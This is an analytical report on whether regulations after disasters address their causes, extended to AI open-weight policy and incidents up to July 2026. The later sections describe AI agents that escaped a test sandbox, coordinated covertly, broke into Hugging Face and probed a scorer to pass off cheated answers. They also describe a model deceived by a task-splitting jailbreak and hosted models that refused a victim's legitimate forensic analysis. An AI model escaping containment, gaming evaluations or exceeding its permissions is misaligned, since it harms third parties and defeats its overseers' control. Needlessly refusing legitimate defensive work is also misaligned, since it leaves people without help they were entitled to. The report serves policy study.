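Of the six best-known measures, only the MAX law and the Log4j plan fully address the causes of the incidents that prompted them. In the other four cases, a less famous measure addressed the causes better. Process safety rules followed Bhopal in the 1990s, the FAA ordered stall-recovery training after Colgan, Texas passed a fertiliser storage law after West, and TSA made pipeline operators control access and separate their networks after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The best-known measure is therefore often a poor guide to how well the whole response addressed the causes.

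### Five possible explanations

Several things might plausibly make a measure fit. The next table checks five of them against the headline measures.

| | Bhopal | Colgan | West | 737 MAX | Colonial | Log4j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the headline measure fit? | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent investigation finished first | Partly | Yes, but after the House had voted | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
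| Cause fits in one sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ready-made proposal | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organised group that gains | Yes | Yes | Weaker than its opponents | No | No | Yes |
| Similar event before the measure | Yes | No | Yes, abroad | Yes | Loosely | No |

No other row in the table matches the first. West shows most clearly that an early investigation doesn't guarantee a rule that addresses the cause. The Chemical Safety Board reported a year before the EPA issued its rule, which still left out the substance that exploded. After Colonial, TSA issued directives that addressed the causes well without a full investigation. The MAX law did need investigators, since Congress could hardly have written it in the month after the first crash.

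A cause that can be stated in one sentence helps people act fast, but it may not give legislators anything to regulate. In the 2009 Colgan Air crash, the captain pulled the control column back when he should have let the nose drop, and Congress can't forbid that mistake. The 2013 fertilizer explosion in West, Texas, is a clearer case of rules not following from a simple cause, because bad storage did suggest a remedy and the EPA chose others.

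Proposals that existed before a disaster led to some of the rules that addressed its causes worst and some that addressed them better. The MAX law addressed the causes well without an existing proposal. The result seems to depend on the problem the proposal's drafters had in mind. Right-to-know campaigners were thinking largely of everyday exposure to chemicals, the pilots' union was thinking of qualifications, and the drafters of Biden's order were thinking of SolarWinds. The people who wanted money for open-source maintainers were thinking of flaws very like the one in Log4j.

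An organised group that gains from a measure helps it pass and survive, but the measure may still not address the causes of the disaster. The 1,500-hour rule had the most determined supporters of any measure in the table, yet one of the weakest links to its accident. Colonial is an exception to this pattern too, since nobody had to campaign for the pipeline directives.

After Bhopal and the Lion Air crash, a second event prompted action because it discredited a reassuring explanation of the first. Repeated disasters have not changed the EPA's position on ammonium nitrate, which also exploded in the Chinese port of Tianjin in 2015 and in Beirut.

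The measures that addressed a disaster's causes, including the less famous ones, had two things in common. Someone already had a remedy for that kind of failure or had time to write one, and the businesses that would pay for it could not stop it. The FAA could draw on the NTSB's earlier recommendations about stalls, and TSA on its voluntary guidelines and emergency powers. After Bhopal, there was no remedy ready until engineers had worked out process safety rules, while businesses were able to block the proposal to list ammonium nitrate. This explanation fits all six cases, but it was easy to make it fit because the outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on other events.

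### Oil spills, drugs and guns

The largest collection of such cases is *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University. Its ten case studies cover oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors mostly chose crises that were followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to explain how rules change rather than whether they do. Their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, suggests Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as crises that produced little new regulation, and the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a large reform that no crisis prompted.

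In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) lists what separates significant reform from cosmetic reform. The first item is stalled plans that a government has already put work into. The list also includes severe harm with recognisable victims and villains, a feeling that the crisis could happen here, a persuasive story about it, and repeated events, which add pressure and give experts time to improve their ideas. He warns that the process often takes a decade or more. Bhopal fits the list well, but a reform can be significant in the sense that it changes a lot and still miss the cause of the disaster.

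The chapter on the Deepwater Horizon spill comes closest to testing whether new rules address a disaster's causes. The rig explosion in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the Interior Department announced that it would break up its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, which sold drilling leases, collected revenue from oil companies and enforced safety rules. President Obama said this would separate the people who permit drilling from those who keep it safe. On paper, the split addressed a plausible contributing factor, but Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, found that it changed little about how the staff worked together. Reformers had debated the agency's structure for years, but they had wanted to merge functions so that the government would collect its revenue properly. The government had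 created the agency in 1982 partly because dividing the work had caused neglect and turf wars.

A less publicized measure addressed the causes more directly. Since the early 1990s the regulator had worked with the oil industry's trade association on safety management plans, in which a company identifies the hazards of its operations and explains how it will control them. Officials began drafting a rule in 2006 but made the plans mandatory only in October 2010, six months after the explosion and before the presidential commission on the spill had reported. This fits the pattern from the six cases, because the remedy already existed and the oil companies were in no position to delay it.

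Opponents of stricter offshore drilling rules would have been in a better position a year after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The New York Times and the Washington Post ran 20 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in March 2010, the month before the spill, and more than 200 in May, but coverage was approaching its usual level by August. In the 14 years before the spill, regulation was a substantial topic at one congressional hearing with staff from the offshore drilling regulator. It was a substantial topic at 13 in 2010 and 3 in 2012. Gallup found that Americans preferred economic growth to environmental protection by 15 points just before the spill and by 18 points a year later.

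Older cases show that a broad reform and a precise one can be adopted together. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin used the American drug law of 1938 to test the idea that tragedies produce regulation, which they called commonplace but almost unexamined. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), 105 patients died, and the law at the time did not require the company to test the product for toxicity before selling it.

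Congress was already considering a bill to replace the old drug law when the deaths occurred. Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the bill's supporters and opponents had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but that Congress had stalled, and the deaths hastened the final vote. FDA's *Part II* lists the reforms that officials had been seeking, including food standards, factory inspections, a ban on false medical claims and control over cosmetics. Few of these would have kept the elixir off the market. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug was safe before selling it, which would have kept the elixir off the market.

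Studies of American gun laws can include mass shootings that led to no change in the law. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares gun laws before and after mass shootings in the states where they happened with gun laws in all other states. The data cover 20,409 bills and 3,199 enacted laws from 1990 to 2014, according to Schofield (2022). State legislatures considered 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the annual number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled. The researchers found no significant effect on laws that tighten restrictions or on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed.

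Mass shootings therefore led to very little of the tightening of gun laws that most outsiders would expect, and in some states they led to looser laws. Supporters of looser laws see a different cause, believing that more armed citizens would have stopped the gunman. The shootings drew attention to guns, but the party in power determined which way the laws changed. A later ProMarket analysis of votes on more than 15,000 state firearm bills found that legislators still rarely depart from their party's position, even though mass shootings have become more frequent.

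The broadest quantitative study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), used governments' ratings of their own progress under a 2005 United Nations framework for reducing disaster risk. Governments rated themselves on 22 activities, from 1 for minor achievement to 5 for comprehensive achievement. The study compared the change in 85 countries' average ratings between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number of disasters in the earlier period and with the deaths, economic losses and people affected, all relative to each country's own history. Ratings rose in 63 countries and fell in 17, but countries that had suffered more did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

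This is good evidence against the belief that a bad enough disaster will bring reform on its own. However, the governments scored themselves, and one that had just handled a flood badly may have given itself a more honest score. The evidence also applies less to industrial accidents, because a flood has no manufacturer whose conduct a legislature can regulate.

### Treaties after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

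International agreements raise a separate question, because governments can agree only if others do. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, reviewed several historical "warning shots", meaning events that make a larger future danger seem real. It found that treaties were more likely under five conditions:

- An international body with the expertise and standing to draft an agreement already exists.
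- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main countries' interests point the same way.
- A workable solution is available.

The harm from Three Mile Island stayed inside the United States, and no treaty followed. But the American nuclear industry set up an inspection body that became the model for a worldwide one after Chernobyl. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Swedish workers detected the radiation. Within five months governments negotiated two binding conventions, on early notice of nuclear accidents and on assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union already belonged to, had the staff to draft them. The conventions addressed the secrecy and confusion after the explosion, but not the reactor's design or the operators' mistakes.

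The ozone treaty matched its problem more closely. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, but industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. By the time researchers reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations had a framework for negotiation and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the world has since phased out 98 percent of the chemicals it covers. As in the domestic cases, governments acted once the companies that would pay for the remedy had stopped blocking it.

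The conditions do not determine the outcome, and The Option Space calls its own conclusions a rough map. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. After Covid-19, the World Health Organization was in place to convene governments, but they disputed the origin of the virus, and the agreement took more than three years and does not include the United States. The conditions also concern whether governments reach an agreement, not whether it addresses the cause of the disaster. The Chernobyl conventions were quick and binding but did not address the cause of the explosion.

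### Whether fit is the right standard

Many reformers would object to judging rules by whether they address the causes of the disaster that prompted them. In their view, a disaster creates a chance to pass reforms but doesn't determine which reforms are needed. Someone who has waited ten years to fix a serious danger would be foolish to let a policy window close because the accident that opened it had a slightly different cause.

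Thalidomide is the best example for this objection. The sedative caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies in the late 1950s and early 1960s, mainly in Europe and Australia. Americans largely escaped because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had held up its approval. Congress responded anyway, and in 1962 it required manufacturers to prove that new drugs work. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so this requirement didn't address the harm. Yet many people regard the 1962 law as the foundation of modern drug testing. Its critics also think it fit the disaster poorly, but they count that against it. A Cato Institute article (2024) argues that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has caused deaths for six decades by reducing the number of useful new drugs. The two sides disagree about how the law affected medicine, and its poor fit with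 thalidomide doesn't settle that.

The objection is right that a measure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't fit the disaster that prompted it. The Toxics Release Inventory fitted Bhopal poorly but probably still reduced pollution. But the disaster is not evidence for such a measure. Supporters who appeal to a wider danger have to show by other means that the danger is serious and that the measure reduces it. The 1,500-hour rule failed this test because the FAA could not identify accidents that it would have prevented. A disaster doesn't even prove that the existing rules were bad. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* that some activities carry risk even under good regulation.

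A poorly fitting measure might also take the place of a better one by persuading people that the problem has been dealt with. Carrigan warns of this with symbolic reforms, but he also argues that they can hold off lasting commitments until the public has decided what it really wants. The six cases only weakly support the worry. After Colgan and Colonial, the headline measure and the better-fitting one both went ahead, and the 1938 drug law contained both kinds. West is the only case where a fitting federal measure failed, and industry opposition explains that at least as well as distraction does.

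The test is still useful when a minister or senator promises that a measure will stop the same thing from happening again, because anyone can compare the measure with the investigators' findings.

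## Open-weight rules and AI incidents before July 2026

By July 2026 the United States and the European Union had both considered restricting open-weight models and had largely decided against it. Four AI incidents that became public between November 2025 and early July 2026 did not change those decisions, and officials barely responded to them.

### The position before July 2026

In October 2023 President Biden told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of publishing model weights. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The agency advised the government not to restrict open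 models for now, but to monitor them and keep the option of restricting them later.

The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing the weights adds beyond what closed models and other technologies already pose. It also wanted the government to track how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. The report acknowledged that, with this approach, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model.

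Many experts outside government held a similar view. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), a group of 18 people from AI companies, universities and civil society tentatively found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed. They also thought that a few future models might need a slower, staged release.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but his administration was even friendlier to open weights. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the plan the administration published in July 2025, has a section on encouraging them. Under the plan, developers should decide for themselves whether to publish, and the government should create "a supportive environment" for those that do. The plan gives the usual reasons, such as sparing startups from dependence on a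 closed supplier and protecting organisations' sensitive data, and adds that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. NTIA, which had proposed monitoring open models for risks, now had the job of helping smaller businesses adopt them.

The EU put its position into law. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three that developers of open-source models can avoid:

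- keeping technical documentation for the authorities
- giving documentation to companies that build on the model
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and let others use and modify it for free. The exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of these. The developer of a very large open-weight model therefore has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, just as the developer of a closed model does. The Act doesn't ban publishing the weights. The Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026.

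The last of these measures was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, prompted by a model's capabilities rather than an accident. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it considered too dangerous to release generally because of its hacking ability. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the order to that announcement. Trump had called off a signing ceremony in May because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows 30, as the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive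 Order* (2026) explains.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer these for government testing before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and it does not mention open weights. A developer planning to publish its weights could take part, but the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency.

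### Two weeks without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed this voluntary scheme, his administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for general use. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

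The government was apparently reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and this turned up a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Security leaders backed the company in a letter, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7 among those with the same ability.

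The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its new models before release and agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, concluded that the United States was in effect licensing the most advanced models while officially denying it, under rules that officials seemed to make up as they went along.

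The order could work only because Anthropic controlled access to its models, which the publisher of an open-weight model does not. But customers concluded that a model they use through someone else's service can disappear overnight. Kahn found many more American businesses talking about open models afterwards, although the best open models were Chinese and Washington might restrict those too. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a June letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that businesses and governments would now look for AI that nobody else could cut off. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who helped make Meta's Llama models open, said that being closed is a fundamental flaw of American models, according to TechCentral.ie.

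### Four incidents that changed little

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (Digital Spirits, August 2026), an essay in an AI policy newsletter, listed the incidents that should have alarmed people before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

| Incident | Model | Who made it public | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Closed (Claude) | Anthropic | Held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing |
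| Theft of Mexican government records, December 2025 to February 2026 | Closed (Claude and ChatGPT) | Outside security companies | Little or nothing in Washington |
| Sandbox escape, reported April 2026 | Closed (Claude Mythos Preview) | Anthropic | Nothing about the escape itself |
| JadePuffer ransomware, July 2026 | Unknown | Sysdig, a security company | No known response |

In the first case, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers broke into a small number of these targets. They deceived Claude by splitting the attack into small, harmless-looking tasks and telling Claude it worked for a security firm running defensive tests. Claude did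 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Claude sometimes reported passwords it had made up. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent ten days investigating and banning accounts, and notified the organisations affected.

Three Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives responded by asking Anthropic, Google and a quantum security company to testify. In their letters, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the chairmen treat the attack mainly as a warning about China, which might one day combine AI with quantum computers to break encryption. They also acknowledge that the attack happened despite strong safeguards. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, concluded that Americans should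 use AI to defend themselves. Members concentrated on Anthropic's report at the hearing on 17 December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, but the hearing was the strongest response that Digital Spirits could find in Washington.

Claude is a closed model, yet the disclosure immediately set off an argument about open ones. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that after Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation, LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence". He saw the danger as a company seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. The debate shifted from closed models to open ones again after the Hugging Face intrusion eight months later.

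The Mexican case did far more visible damage. Someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities, and AI did about three quarters of the work. The attacker took hundreds of millions of records, among them taxpayers' financial details and information about victims of domestic violence, and gained control of the systems that run the state of Jalisco's computers. Anthropic published no dedicated report on the attack. Digital Spirits calls it wildly under-reported, but the paper is about Washington and does not describe the Mexican authorities' response.

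The sandbox escape is the closest of the four to a loss-of-control incident. During testing, Mythos Preview broke out of its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, reached the open internet and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, the technical document that comes with a new model. The escape was similar to what OpenAI's models did in July, but it harmed nobody.

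On 1 July, Sysdig discovered a ransomware attacker that it named JadePuffer. The company considers this the first documented case of an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack from beginning to end. Digital Spirits does not identify the model, so the attacker may have used an open one, a closed one or both. Most people in AI policy missed the report.

### Why so little followed

Birkland's definition of a focusing event suggests some explanations, including that the harm was hard to see. This fits the espionage, because copying a company's data causes no visible damage, and the sandbox escape, which did no damage. It doesn't fit Mexico, where the loss was enormous. Three Mile Island also showed that a focusing event doesn't strictly need to cause harm.

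Another explanation is that the news came through specialist channels and did not reach the public and policymakers at the same time. Cybersecurity publications covered JadePuffer, and few people read a 244-page system card. Anthropic knew about the Chinese espionage operation two months before the public did. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the espionage story made front pages and still faded within weeks.

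The lack of a victim who spoke up probably mattered more. Anthropic did not name any of the thirty targets, and the sandbox escape had no victim. The Mexican agencies and the people in their records were identifiable, but they were not constituents of anyone in Congress. Bhopal's victims were not constituents either, which had allowed Congress to treat the disaster as foreign. None of the four incidents appears to have produced campaigners like the families of Flight 3407.

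These three explanations don't fully account for the espionage case. It was sudden news, apparently the first of its kind, and it came from a well-known company with a foreign enemy to blame. Kingdon's account helps, because an administration that wanted less AI regulation was unlikely to open a policy window, and the attack fitted its existing priorities of competing with China and using AI for defence. By June 2026 the politics had shifted enough for an executive order on advanced models, and it took an announcement about hacking ability to prompt it.

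The reporting rules were also poorly suited to catching such events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared them with ten real incidents and found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly require a report only after confirmed harm. California also sets a high threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. One trigger, for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, requires no harm. International aviation rules, by contrast, call for investigating near misses. An AI company whose model escapes a sandbox usually decides for itself whether to tell the public and how prominently.

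### Whether it matters who announces the incident

Digital Spirits argues that the standing of whoever announces an incident may matter as much as its severity. On this view, the July intrusion got officials' attention partly because AI companies themselves stressed its importance. By contrast, small security firms reported the Mexican theft and JadePuffer, and Anthropic mentioned the sandbox escape deep in a technical document. The essay concludes that people have to build warning shots deliberately, with a clear story and a credible messenger.

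Mythos Preview offers some of the best evidence for this. Anthropic announced the model's hacking ability prominently and put the escape in its system card. The government acted on the hacking ability and ignored the escape. But the hacking ability also threatened the government's own networks, which would have worried officials however they heard about it.

The espionage case is the clearest counterexample. Anthropic published a report on it and the press covered it widely, yet the only response was one hearing. Critics also distrusted Anthropic because they thought it stood to gain from public alarm. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy based on "fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

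The most forceful government action of the period came in the June standoff, after a jailbreak report reached officials privately. Nobody had announced an incident, and the company with the most expertise on the model said the danger was minor. The report led to action because it reached the right officials. The Log4j flaw also suggests that a warning can prompt action without a famous messenger. A Chinese security company's post made the flaw public, and governments acted within days because their own systems contained it.

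The essay's comparison is also confounded by severity, as its author acknowledges. The July intrusion was technically more serious than similar cases at Anthropic because OpenAI's model found and used a previously unknown software flaw. Since only one incident drew wide attention and several did not, it is hard to tell whether the company announcing it or its severity made the difference. A prominent announcement by a well-known company probably helps an incident get attention, but in the one case before July that can be checked, such an announcement did not lead to new rules.

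### Why the known cases involved closed models

Three of the four incidents involved closed models. In the espionage case, the attackers used prompts to get past a developer's safeguards, and in the sandbox escape, the developer's containment failed. Limits on publishing weights would not have addressed either cause. At best, they would have been hazard-level measures, since they might make AI-assisted hacking harder in general.

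This doesn't show that open models are safer, because misuse of closed models is easier to find. Anthropic caught the Chinese operation by monitoring its own service, and it published what it found. Nobody can monitor a model that way when it runs on an attacker's own computers, as NTIA pointed out in 2024. Outside investigators can still find traces on the victim's machines, as they did in Mexico and with JadePuffer, but they may not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

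Attackers also had reason to choose closed models because they were more capable, though that advantage was shrinking by the summer of 2026. One security firm claimed that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had matched Mythos. Kahn thought this was overstated because only Mythos had shown it could link flaws into a working attack without human help, which is harder than finding them. He expected an open model to do the same within months.

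## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and its causes

In July 2026 an AI incident got the attention that the four earlier ones had not. OpenAI was testing its models for hacking ability when agents running on them got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody directed them to do this, so it was a loss-of-control incident. The models were closed, but Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack, and for five days it named an open-weight model as a possible source.

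### From an outage to an intrusion

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox without direct internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes trouble as early as May, when agents in training runs left notes for one another on an internal software service, effectively using it as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet when they were not supposed to. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents took the service down. Security staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and let the hacking evaluations resume on 7 July.

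By the end of 8 July the agents were back online and had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working, publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's full technical report. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

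In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. Even so, according to SANS, a security training organisation, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell stray test code from real malware.

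Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI found out what had happened because its agents went on to attack its own network. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there, and the same day agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets.

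On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August.

### What the first accounts got wrong

In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of models that included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later the company explained that the second model was an internal prototype it had never planned to release, though the first description had suggested its next product. The August report attributes most of the intrusion to this prototype, which is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data. A rule that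 applies only when a company releases a model would therefore not have covered the main model involved.

The early explanation of the motive was also incomplete. OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. Some had read that ExploitGym checks how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

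OpenAI's July statement also credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI did not connect the two until a week later.

### Contributing factors

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated Log4j, would have been the natural body to examine this incident, but the government had dismissed its members in January 2025. The public account of the causes therefore comes mostly from the two companies. METR and Redwood Research worked independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Within those limits, the findings point to eight contributing factors:

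- OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. It wanted to measure the most they could do, so it switched off the filters that block hacking requests. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its commercial products.
- Training had rewarded cheating. In one case an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward for succeeding. This kind of behaviour became more common as training went on.
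- The agents had no acceptable way to give up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and let some agents work far longer on a task than its customers' agents can. About 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.
- Agents shared information when they should have been working alone. METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent paused because the target lay outside its task, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part.
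- Containment had a weak point. The sandbox relied on a piece of outside software that contained flaws nobody knew about, and there were too few independent barriers behind it.
- Staff did not recognise the early signs. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. An alert on 27 June led responders to the board again, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not understand what the agents' communication meant.
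- OpenAI detected the intrusion late. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these evaluations.
- Hugging Face had weaknesses of its own. Its data-processing software had exploitable flaws, and a configuration error had given one internal account much broader permissions than it should have had, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Its security system did connect the signs of an attack, but it gave the alert too low a priority to call out the staff on duty, as the security company Anzenna explains.

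OpenAI's later experiments suggest that its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in commercial products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

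Both results deserve some caution. OpenAI calls the first preliminary, and improved the monitoring when it already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

Most of these conditions were under OpenAI's control, and none of them depended on whether anyone had published a model's weights. Keeping the weights private did help OpenAI respond. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads it knew of that used the prototype's family of models, and it then locked the weights away. On 29 July it found one more version and shut that down too.

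### The part open weights played

Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion first. The company then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse it. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* gives this order correctly. A common error is to say that GLM-5.2 detected the attack, as Forlini (2026) did on 20 July in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

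Staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to learn which credentials the agents had touched and which of their actions had done real damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the team first sent the records to leading hosted models, meaning closed models that run on their developers' servers. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

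The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The US government had restricted Fable in June, apparently because it thought the model's safeguards were too weak, but in July those safeguards were strict enough to obstruct a company under attack.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model helped staff decode the agents' disguised commands and reconstruct the sequence of events in hours rather than the usual days. A plain search of the records had found only a quarter of the stolen credentials. Because the model ran in-house, no credentials or attack data left the company.

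Hugging Face drew a narrow lesson from this. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Vetted access would be another way to solve the same problem. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams access to its models for defensive work. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at SANS who co-wrote a review of the incident, argues in a SANS post that asking a supplier for an exception is no substitute for having a model the team has already tested. His argument is convincing for a company in an emergency, particularly over a weekend. But a model that will analyse attack code for anyone can also help attackers, and one investigation is not enough to tell which use is more common.

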